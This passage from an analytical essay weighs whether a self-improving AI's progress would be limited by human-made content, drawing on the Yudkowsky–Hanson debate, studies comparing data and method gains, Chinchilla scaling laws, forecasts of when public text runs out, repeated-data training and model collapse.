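Yudkowsky had a more basic reason to distrust arguments from history. He thought that past progress lacked a feedback loop that self-improving AI would have, and used an investment to illustrate the difference. Someone who owns a bond and spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total received grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. Someone who reinvests the interest earns more each year, as in

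d*y*/d*t* = *my*

and the total then grows exponentially. People have used their brains to produce better knowledge and tools, but they have not been able to reinvest the results in better brains. An AI that improves its own learning methods could do so. Yudkowsky thought that the lack of this kind of feedback explained why Engelbart's team had not pulled ahead.

Yudkowsky describes the strength of the feedback with *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. In AI, it is roughly the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Improvements multiply if *k* is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Yudkowsky explained Eurisko's stall as the second case, because the changes it made to its heuristics did not improve it enough to find many more.

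A shortage of content can lower *k*. Suppose each improvement would lead to 1.2 others if data were plentiful, but a third of those need data that the laboratory doesn't have. Then *k* falls to 0.8, so 100 initial improvements lead to 80 more, then 64, and so on, and the total levels off at 500 instead of growing without limit. The laboratory can make the remaining improvements if the missing data arrives later, but progress will depend on how quickly it arrives. So even in Yudkowsky's model, a moderate shortage of content could prevent a runaway process if *k* would otherwise be only slightly above 1, though it would matter little if *k* would otherwise be 3.

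Hanson objected more broadly that anyone can predict explosive growth by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. In real economies, he argued, dozens of factors influence one another, some run into diminishing returns, and growth is usually steady and exponential. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could use such equations to predict the course of a takeoff, but he thought it would take an unlikely coincidence for the feedback to be just strong enough to keep growth steady.

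### How the predictions turned out

By 2023, readers were going back to the debate to see whose predictions had done better. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, since the leading AI systems don't use its knowledge base. He also better predicted which technology would come first. Hanson thought AI might well begin with scans of human brains running on computers, but as Astral Codex Ten points out, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning.

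Hanson did better on compute. In 2008, Yudkowsky suspected, in what he called a very rough guess, that a mind with roughly human abilities could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even on one from 1996. Such a mind may still be possible in principle, but AI has advanced through training runs that no laboratory could have carried out in 2008.

Readers disagreed most about the role of human content. Some thought Hanson had clearly won, because the most useful AI systems learn mainly by imitating what people have written. Others pointed out that Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and training a Transformer on web text looks a lot like that.

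Part of the disagreement is about what "raw" means. Most web pages are raw data in the sense that nobody prepared them for a machine to learn from, but they are full of facts, explanations and arguments that people took centuries to work out. Hanson had said that AI would need to inherit large parts of "the vast human content heritage", and language models have done so, by a method he thought hopeless. He seems to have been right that AI needed the content, and Yudkowsky seems to have been right that a general learning method could absorb it.

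Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as further evidence for his side, because it played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson considered this weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow programs could progress quickly without much content. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II started by imitating human players, so self-play did not immediately make human examples unnecessary, even in games.

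### What would count as evidence

Experiments like the swap test would support the argument only if they showed that methods are a poor substitute for data, especially in large models. A new method that produced a model as good as today's best from a hundredth of the text would be strong evidence against the argument.

The best way to test whether content has to come from outside is to cut off the outside supply. A laboratory could let one group of AI researchers use only synthetic data and automatically graded tasks, and give another group the same compute plus new human data. If the first group kept up with the second in medicine or management as well as in mathematics and code, the premise that content has to come from outside would be doubtful. Estimates of how much unused human text remains also matter, because a laboratory with plenty left doesn't yet need a substitute.

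Records from inside AI companies could show what automated researchers work on, which of their contributions improve the models, and what delays them. Long waits for new data or for experts would support the argument, while long waits for chips would suggest that compute is the tighter limit.

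## How much past progress came from data and how much from methods

The first premise of the argument from history is that what an AI system can do depends mainly on how much content it has. If this holds for modern AI as well as for expert systems, past advances should owe more to new data than to new methods. Two writers have checked this by listing the famous advances and what came just before each one, and both concluded that data mattered more.

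### Lists of famous breakthroughs

In 2016 the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross looked at six well-known advances and asked how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time. The dates come from Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*:

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
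| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM Watson's win at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's recognition of objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

On average, the algorithms behind the breakthroughs were about 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that such methods often sit unused in the literature until someone supplies a good dataset.

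The list is selective, because Wissner-Gross chose from the "most publicized" advances. Other advances still needed a method after the data was available. Records of games between strong Go players were available for many years before AlphaGo. The public archive of protein structures held about 50,000 entries by 2008, but AlphaFold did not predict most shapes accurately until 2020.

Wissner-Gross also dated algorithms from the first publication of a broad family of methods, but datasets from the release of the particular edition used. Watson's copy of Wikipedia was a year old, for example, though Wikipedia had existed for ten. DeepMind published the variant of Q-learning behind its Atari player in 2013. Under the rule for datasets, that algorithm would have been two years old, the same age as the collection of games. The comparison also leaves out compute, which mattered a great deal for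 Deep Blue, a machine with hundreds of custom chess chips.

The AI researcher Jack Morris made a similar case about more recent advances in a 2025 essay, Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. Morris counts four breakthroughs on the way to current language models and connects each to a source of data that nobody had used on a large scale before:

- Deep neural networks, from 2012, learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs.
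- Transformers, from 2017, learned from the text of the web.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Morris dates to 2022, learned from people's judgments of which answers were better.
- Reasoning models, from 2024, learned from verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer.

Morris argues that the underlying methods were all known by the 1990s. But most of the data sources were old too. Compilers had existed for about seventy years when reasoning models began to learn from them, and the web was already enormous in 2010. Each time, the new element was a model that could learn from the source. By writing that Transformers "unlocked" the web's text, Morris gives much of the credit to the Transformer.

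Morris's better argument is that without Transformers, researchers might have used LSTMs or some other design to learn from the same text. As evidence, Morris describes a group that spent about a year adjusting a quite different kind of network until it roughly matched a Transformer trained on the same data. Morris takes this as a hint that each dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it. It could also mean that one group caught up with a known result and then stopped. Later measurements suggest that LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times more compute.

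Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. The estimate uses a Shapley decomposition, which compares an older and a newer model and averages how much each change would add across every possible order of making the changes, so the result doesn't depend on which change is counted first.

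"Data" in this analysis means only the number of training images, so the result counts less against the claim that data drives everything than it appears to. The analysis measures progress in image classification after suitable collections already existed, so it can't show how much the field's progress depended on having ImageNet at all. All three percentages are consistent with the view that ImageNet made fifteen years of progress possible.

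### How people measure progress in methods

Most estimates for language models use the compute multiplier, which researchers measure in two main ways. The first is to train models of several sizes with an old recipe and a new one, plot the scores against compute, and compare how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same score. This is expensive for large models, so most published estimates use the second way, which relies on models that companies have already released. Researchers either choose a score and track how quickly the least compute any model used to reach it falls from year to year, or fit a statistical model in which performance depends on compute and date, and attribute to the date whatever improvement the compute doesn't explain.

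People have usually called this remainder algorithmic progress. It includes better network designs, but it can also include cleaner data, distillation from larger models and errors in the compute estimates. Epoch AI now says that its measure covers data quality and training techniques as well as algorithms.

In 2024, Epoch researchers led by Anson Ho estimated that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance had been falling threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Their range for the yearly figure was 1.5 to 64. Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI collects later estimates with central values from 3 to 20 times a year. The methods behind these estimates can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about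 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

Another weakness of the 2024 model is that it assumed all laboratories had equally good methods and data at any given time. Ho accepts the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that this could have badly distorted the result, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

None of these estimates can divide the remainder between methods and data. For that, someone has to run something like the swap test.

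### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han did this in an experiment that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2026. The training recipes ranged from GPT-2's, from 2019, to that of OLMo-2, an openly documented model. Between the two, researchers had found better optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters) and better ways to represent word positions and keep the numbers inside the network in a sensible range. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered.

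Patel and Han trained each model with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. For each compute budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between model size and amount of text. They gave every model the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and the same limit on how much text it could process at once. They also adjusted the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, because a bad choice can make a good recipe look poor.

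At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, or about 51% a year, and six years of better methods gave 3.7, or about 24% a year.

When Patel and Han compared the full 2019 combination with the full 2025 combination, they found a gain of 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The separate gains would multiply to about 44-fold if they were independent, so they overlap a good deal when measured in compute, even though the effects of recipe and data on benchmark scores nearly add up.

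Because the gains overlap, the credit given to data and to methods depends on which is counted first. If both separate figures start from the 2019 combination, a laboratory that already had the 2025 data would have gained only about 1.25-fold by adopting the 2025 recipe, while one that already had the 2025 recipe would have gained about 4-fold from the new data. Data contributes more in either order, though when the recipe comes first, its lead is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

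The largest of these training runs used roughly a hundredth of the compute that OpenAI used for the original GPT-2, and perhaps a ten-millionth of what the largest recent models need. That is too small to show the value of methods designed for large runs. For example, extra normalisation layers keep large models stable during training. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the Transformer's attention step, saves time and memory without reducing the number of operations.

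Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data or expert-written examples, the kinds of data that laboratories now pay most for, so their figure for data could be too low. The results for individual years are noisy. The 2022 recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, and each of the 49 combinations in the full comparison was trained only once.

The choice of benchmarks may exaggerate the contribution of data. The benchmarks were fairly easy, and the builders of the later datasets had often chosen their filters by checking which ones raised scores on similar tests. Model designers have had less opportunity to tune their work to particular questions, since a better optimizer helps with whatever text the model is trained on.

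### The Transformer and the effect of scale

The experiment also starts after the biggest change in method, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues covered a longer period and asked which inventions had produced Epoch's 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure how much worse it gets. They took a small modern Transformer and changed its activation function, position encoding, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and optimizer. Most of these changes accounted for less than a 2-fold gain, and all the tested improvements since the LSTM together accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. They then added rough estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested, including a factor of 3 for better datasets. This brought the total gain they could explain in small models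 to only about 76-fold.

Most of the rest seems to come from the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

A gap like this can grow without anyone inventing anything else. The part of a model's error that training can remove tends to fall as a power of compute:

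error = *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

where *C* is compute and *a* measures how quickly more compute helps. Suppose *a* is 0.10 for a Transformer and 0.08 for an LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, the LSTM needs an amount proportional to *C* raised to the power 0.10/0.08, or 1.25. The ratio between them therefore grows as *C*^0.25, so it rises tenfold whenever the Transformer's compute rises ten-thousandfold.

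Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to 2023 training budgets and estimate that replacing LSTMs with early Transformers produced a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6. Together, these factors multiply to about 3,360. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the gain when shares are measured by logarithms, which is the fair comparison for factors that multiply.

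Chinchilla scaling shows how closely methods and data can depend on each other. Under the earlier advice, a laboratory with ten times the compute would make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that increasing both by about the same factor, roughly 3.2, worked better. A laboratory can benefit from this new idea only if it has the extra text.

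The figure of 352 is much less certain than the ablation results. As Ho points out, it comes from extending measurements on very small models by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a slight error in the exponents makes a large difference. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360. The paper may also underestimate some methods. It credits mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, with a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, and in both studies the gains grew with compute.

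Even so, the gap widens from 8-fold to 29-fold within the range of the experiments, which would be hard to explain if methods made little difference. This counts against Morris's suggestion that LSTMs might have done nearly as well, although another design might have.

If a newer method's advantage over an older one grows with compute, using a baseline as old as the LSTM also exaggerates recent progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies instead compare their methods every few months, which would mostly avoid this problem. If so, the companies' estimates may reflect new inventions better than public estimates do, but outsiders would need to see the measurements to check.

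### Why prediction error can hide the value of data

Gundlach and colleagues did not run any experiments on datasets, and their metric would have made that difficult. They scored models by loss, the average of −log *p* on text the model has not seen. Loss is smooth and easy to measure, but it depends on the choice of test text and weights every token equally.

Suppose a test passage of 1,000 tokens includes the one-token answer to an arithmetic problem. An old model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1. A new model, trained on many more worked examples, gives it 0.9. This lowers the average loss by ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002. But if the worked examples replaced ordinary web pages, the new model may be slightly worse at predicting the other 999 tokens. If the loss on each rises by 0.01, the average loss rises by about 0.008 overall, so the new model looks worse even though it is much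 better at the problem.

Figures from OpenAI show a similar mismatch in practice. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning involves both new methods and new practice tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more, but neither would show up in pretraining loss.

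Epoch's 22,000-fold estimate also relied on prediction error. Some readers of the Gundlach paper subtracted the gains it could explain from Epoch's total and concluded that data must account for all of the remainder, or for at most that much. One of them said so when sharing the essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and a co-author of the Gundlach paper replied in the comments that it supports neither conclusion. The remainder could come from tokenizers, small inventions or errors in the extrapolation, and better data may have improved what models can do without reducing their prediction error very much.

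Benchmarks have the opposite weakness, because developers can choose data to suit them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method for doing this, which ranks web pages by how closely they resemble benchmark examples. This is a sensible way to build a useful model if the benchmark resembles the work people want done, but it also means that part of a large measured gain from data may come from preparing for the test.

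The two main studies therefore disagree less than they seem to:

| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019 to 2025 | 2012 to 2023 |
| Score | Ten benchmarks | Prediction error |
| Gain from methods | 3.7-fold | Under 10-fold in small models, about 3,360-fold when extended to 2023 budgets |
| Gain from data | 12-fold | Not tested |
| Includes the change to Transformers | No | Yes |

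Both studies found that changes to the Transformer since its invention have helped small models fairly little. According to Forethought, four such changes together produced only about a 1.3-fold gain in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, less than the 3.5-fold expected from their separate effects. Patel and Han found a 3.7-fold gain, but they included more changes and a later end date.

### Comparing finished models

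Before Patel and Han ran their experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that a large part of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. In the clearest example, Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. Their designs are almost identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Meta trained Llama 2 mainly on web pages, whereas Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on vast numbers of synthetic problems in mathematics, code and general knowledge, written to teach the skills that benchmarks test.

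Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so at the same model size Qwen3 also used about eighteen times as much pretraining compute. Some of its improvement over Llama 2 must have come from the extra compute, and some from reinforcement learning. Millidge recognised that a comparison like this could not settle whether data or methods mattered more. He proposed training old and new recipes on old and new datasets with the same compute, and predicted that the datasets would matter most. Patel and Han later did roughly this on a small scale, and the prediction held.

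Millidge also points to spending on data. Surge AI and Scale AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, much of it for examples and practice tasks prepared by doctors, scientists and other experts. This reminded Millidge of expert systems, except that experts now demonstrate their reasoning instead of having engineers write it down as rules. The spending is good evidence that laboratories expect expert data to help, but weaker evidence of how much they gain from it compared with new methods, because a good idea can cost very little.

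A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to divide up the gains in one case. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. In 2026, nanochat, a small open-source project, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with a model that cost $73 to train, almost 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient software 2.5 and better data 8. The author acknowledges that these are guesses chosen to multiply to 600. Moving a factor of 2 from data to algorithms would not contradict anything known about nanochat.

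It is hard to tell from a finished model how much of its performance came from data and how much from methods. A commenter on the essay noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two openly documented families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence that DeepMind had better methods. The essay's author replied that Gopher's training data contained about twenty times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, and nobody outside DeepMind can rerun Gopher on the other models' data to find out.

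Ho knows of no better argument for the data explanation than Millidge's, but is not fully convinced. Ho believes better data and scale-dependent methods were both important. Ho thinks data probably better explains the most recent progress, because models improved over the year before the review even though training compute grew little. The Transformer's advantage grows only when compute does, so it can't easily explain this improvement. But new reinforcement learning methods appeared in the same period, and Ho notes that too little public information exists about this stage of training to measure progress in it reliably.

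A reader of Ho's review on Epoch AI's newsletter saw a pattern much like Morris's. The reader said that whenever progress had seemed about to slow in the previous five years, laboratories had moved on to something new, from web text to human ratings, then to practice tasks and letting models think for longer. The reader argued that returns from many of these were already diminishing, and that laboratories would have used up much of the benefit by the time AI took over research. If so, past gains from data would be a poor guide to future ones.

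### What the premise gets right

Patel and Han's result is the best direct evidence for the first premise, but it supports a version about the quality of content. The premise as stated is about how much content a system has, and quantity probably had little to do with the 12-fold gain. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters. With 10¹⁹ operations, that means about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection has 9 billion, so the models did not run out of old text. They did better with the new text mainly because somebody had chosen better pages.

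The best collections are made by discarding most of the web. The filtered dataset from DataComp-LM, the benchmark for choosing training text, keeps only about 1% of the original crawl. A small language model's abilities therefore depend heavily on which content it is trained on, and more content helps mainly when there is enough compute to train on it.

This weakens the link between the premise and the rest of the argument, because a filter is a reusable method and AI researchers could try to build better ones. Patel and Han did not measure how much of the 12-fold gain came from better filters and how much from new raw pages, but the filters' share is probably large because most of their collections draw on the same web crawl. A shortage of outside content would not have prevented that part of the progress.

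The Transformer is another reason to qualify the premise. DENDRAL's success suggested that knowledge matters most once a program has a method good enough to use it, and the same seems true here. Between 2019 and 2025, everyone in Patel and Han's comparison already had a Transformer, so it is not surprising that data explained more of the remaining differences. Methods would probably have explained much more in a comparison that began in 2012.

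### Whether the results apply to the largest models

Good filters help a small model because it is trained on only a fraction of the available text, and filtering can make that fraction the best text. A large training run can exhaust the best text and repeat it, with less benefit each time. At some point, adding new text of lower quality should help more than repeating the best text again.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested how the effect of filtering depends on compute. They made five filtered versions of a web sample of about 670 million tokens, the strictest of which kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of different sizes on them and on the unfiltered sample, for different lengths of time. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute and the best with enough compute, though only models with at least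 330 million parameters benefited from it.

Even adding web pages with the words in random order to the training data improved large models, possibly because a scrambled sentence about France and Paris still shows that the two words are related.

However, Mohri and colleagues predict that a web crawl of 240 trillion tokens would not beat a standard filtered version until training used around 10³⁰ operations, at least a thousand times more than current runs use. Laboratories therefore still have good reason to filter, but less strictly as their models grow. For one collection, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* estimates that the best share to keep rises from about the top 3% of pages at 10¹⁹ operations to the top 10% at 10²³. For another, the best share at 10²³ is 30%.

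These results suggest that the 12-fold gain from data would be smaller in a frontier model. As further evidence, Gundlach and colleagues note that in larger experiments, using 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, though DataComp-LM claims a 10-fold gain for its own dataset. The gains from methods such as the Transformer and mixture-of-experts designs, by contrast, seem to grow with scale. Methods might therefore account for more of the progress in pretraining at the frontier than they did in Patel and Han's small models.

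That still leaves out the expert-written examples and practice tasks that laboratories use after pretraining. Patel and Han say many of the gains in the previous two years came from reinforcement learning, which neither their experiment nor the Gundlach paper covers. If those gains came mostly from new tasks, data could be as important as Millidge thinks, even if web filtering hardly matters any more.

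In November 2026, OpenAI released the prediction error of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private text from its codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers a more ordinary explanation for this than AI systems doing research or some new method. OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. When it succeeded, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a lot of unused compute at once. This fits the sudden change in the trend. gw doesn't claim to know that the explanation is true, but presents it as the one that alternatives should have to improve on.

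Better data could also have contributed. The test text is code, so a model trained on more good code would do better on it without any change in method. OpenAI could separate these explanations by training smaller models on each combination of its 2024 and 2026 recipes and data, at several levels of compute, and checking whether the advantages of the newer recipe and the newer data grow or shrink. This would cost far less than a full training run and would test the first premise on the kinds of data that leading laboratories use.

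## The supply of human text and what synthetic text can replace

The argument from history assumes that content comes from outside an AI system and that a cleverer system can't get it much faster. Human text is a good test of this because researchers have measured how much a shortage of text hurts a model and how far substitutes can make up for it.

### The floor set by a fixed amount of text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study behind Chinchilla scaling, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One formula fitted the final loss of these models fairly well:

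*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because even a perfect predictor can't always guess the next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

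If *D* stays fixed and *N* grows without limit, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches *E* + *B*/*D*^*b*, a floor that a larger model cannot get below.

The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. To test their conclusions, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With that much text, the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.16. Ten times as much text would lower it to about 0.09. Because loss is based on the logarithm of probability, a data term of 0.16 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 15% less probability than it would after training on unlimited text.

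In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. They got different constants, mainly because the software used for the 2022 fit had stopped before it found the best values, as the original researchers confirmed.

| | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
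| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term at 70 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Data term at 14 trillion tokens | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Floor with 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.85 | 1.89 |

The refit roughly halves the estimate of how much having too little text hurts a model. With the 2022 constants, training Chinchilla on ten times as much text would have helped almost as much as making the model infinitely large, but with the refit it would have helped only about half as much as infinite size.

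Neither version is reliable for much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, when fitted to small training runs, predicted larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute between them grew.

The floor also depends on the training method. Hoffmann and colleagues used one standard method and assumed that a model sees each piece of text only once. With a method that let the model learn more from each token, *B* would be smaller or *b* larger, so the same text would give a lower floor.

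### How soon public text could run out

Under Chinchilla scaling, a laboratory with four times the compute needs twice the text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the web grows by about 3%. At those rates, demand for text would double every year and supply would hardly change.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known forecast of when training datasets would grow as large as the supply of human text. They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages, with roughly 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, but could hold anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

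They then judged that between 10% and 40% of this text was good enough to use, and that repeating it in training could multiply its effective size by up to five. These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The median forecast was that training sets would use the full stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

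The end of 2026 is at the early edge of that range, and public text does not seem to have run out. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, some of them synthetic, are less than a tenth of the estimated stock. OpenAI's pretraining also sped up in 2026, which would be surprising if the company had no useful text left to add.

However, laboratories are already working around a shortage of good text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) write in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that the amount of available web text is levelling off and that synthetic data is a standard part of training. Most of them work at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets.

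The best text runs short first. In 2022, DeepMind trained its language model Chinchilla on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, but on only about an eighth of the computer code the company had collected. A laboratory that needs more text can usually find some, but the next trillion tokens will probably be less useful than the previous trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens of text, and that its video is equivalent to another 1,350 trillion. But much of the unindexed text is private, and a language model may learn less from a token of video than from a token of text.

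### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to get more from a fixed collection of text is to train on it more than once. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes were almost as good as new text, but that the benefit of further passes fell quickly. After too many passes a model overfits, meaning it memorises sentences from its training text and gets worse at predicting new ones.

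The experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* delayed this point using only 200 million tokens of web text. They greatly strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by pulling a model's parameters towards zero. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. A single model trained this way could eventually match the standard recipe with 2.29 times less text.

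The 5.17-fold saving from averaging models is also an extrapolation, to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best system the researchers trained, an average of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave a 3.75-fold saving. Using an average takes more computation because every model has to run, but distillation avoids most of this extra computation. A single small model trained on text generated by an average of eight models kept 83% of the improvement.

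If the 5.17-fold saving held at Chinchilla's scale, the model's 1.4 trillion training tokens would be equivalent to about 7 trillion. With the 2022 constants, the data term in the loss formula would fall from 0.16 to 0.10.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) used even less text, 100 million tokens, to train models with 1.8 billion parameters. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate during training and saved a copy of the model each time it settled. This gave them up to 128 models from two training runs. Each new copy also learned from the previous copy's predictions. Finally, they used a small sample of unseen text to set each copy's weight in the average.

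This gave a saving of about 12-fold with 256 passes in total and 12.9-fold with 960, so almost four times as much training added very little. These figures are not comparable with the 5.17-fold saving, because Mandal and colleagues measured theirs against the recipe from nanochat, the small open-source project.

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) looked for the best single model instead, since one model takes less compute to run. Min found that the usual batch size (the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates) is too large for repeated text. Smaller batches make the updates noisier, which seems to discourage memorising. With a billion tokens of text, smaller batches increased the number of useful passes from 8 to 20 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Dividing the documents into new sequences on every pass, along with two changes to how the model represents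 tokens, increased it to 32.

But smaller batches also mean more updates, which have to happen one after another. Adding chips can speed up each update only up to a point. Min's extrapolation suggests that training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion different tokens could take over 20 years to get close to its best result. A laboratory with enough chips to replace missing text could therefore still lack the time to train the model.

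These experiments all used at most a few billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than the largest models use. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports savings of at least fivefold at every dataset size tested, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and predicts that the savings will continue at larger sizes. This is encouraging, but the largest models are far outside the range tested.

Even if a fivefold saving held at full scale, it would cover slightly less than two years of growth if training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year. This would come on top of the gain from repeating text, since the standard recipe in the comparison already did that. Once that saving was used up, automated researchers would have to find another of similar size. They might, since experiments on such small collections take little compute and can be run in large numbers, but nobody knows how many more savings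 there are to find.

The same methods may help most with specialist text, which is often scarce even when general text is plentiful. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that a model can train on a small specialist collection many more times if general text is mixed in.

### Model collapse

A laboratory can also use a model to write more text. The best-known danger is *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data.

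A simple version uses numbers instead of text. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and calculates their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). They throw the numbers away, draw 100 new ones from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeat.

The numbers in a sample are always a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the variance calculated from a sample of 100 is, on average, only 99% of the true variance. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A typical run ends at about 13%, and the average is higher because a few runs stay wide. Dividing by 99 instead of 100, the usual statistical correction, keeps the average variance constant, but a typical run still shrinks to about 36%.

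Unusual values disappear first. About three-quarters of samples of 100 from a normal distribution contain no value more than three standard deviations from the mean, and the next generation can't recover values missing from its sample. In text, the equivalent would be rare facts, unusual opinions and uncommon languages.

Keeping the original data prevents this. Suppose we fit each new curve to the original 100 numbers plus 100 drawn from the previous curve. The new variance will be roughly halfway between the original numbers' variance and the previous curve's. If one curve comes out 10% too narrow, the next will be only about 5% too narrow on average. The variance settles at more than 99% of the original sample's, however many generations follow.

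The original numbers keep the curve from drifting, but they can't make it more accurate than they are. If the first sample missed something, the new numbers won't add it.

### Rephrased and generated text

Laboratories generally mix synthetic text with human text, so the version of this experiment in which the model collapses doesn't describe their practice well. They make synthetic text in two ways. In *rephrasing*, a model rewrites an existing web page, and most of the facts come from the page. A model can also write new text, such as a textbook chapter, from a short outline, in which case it has to supply most of the facts itself.

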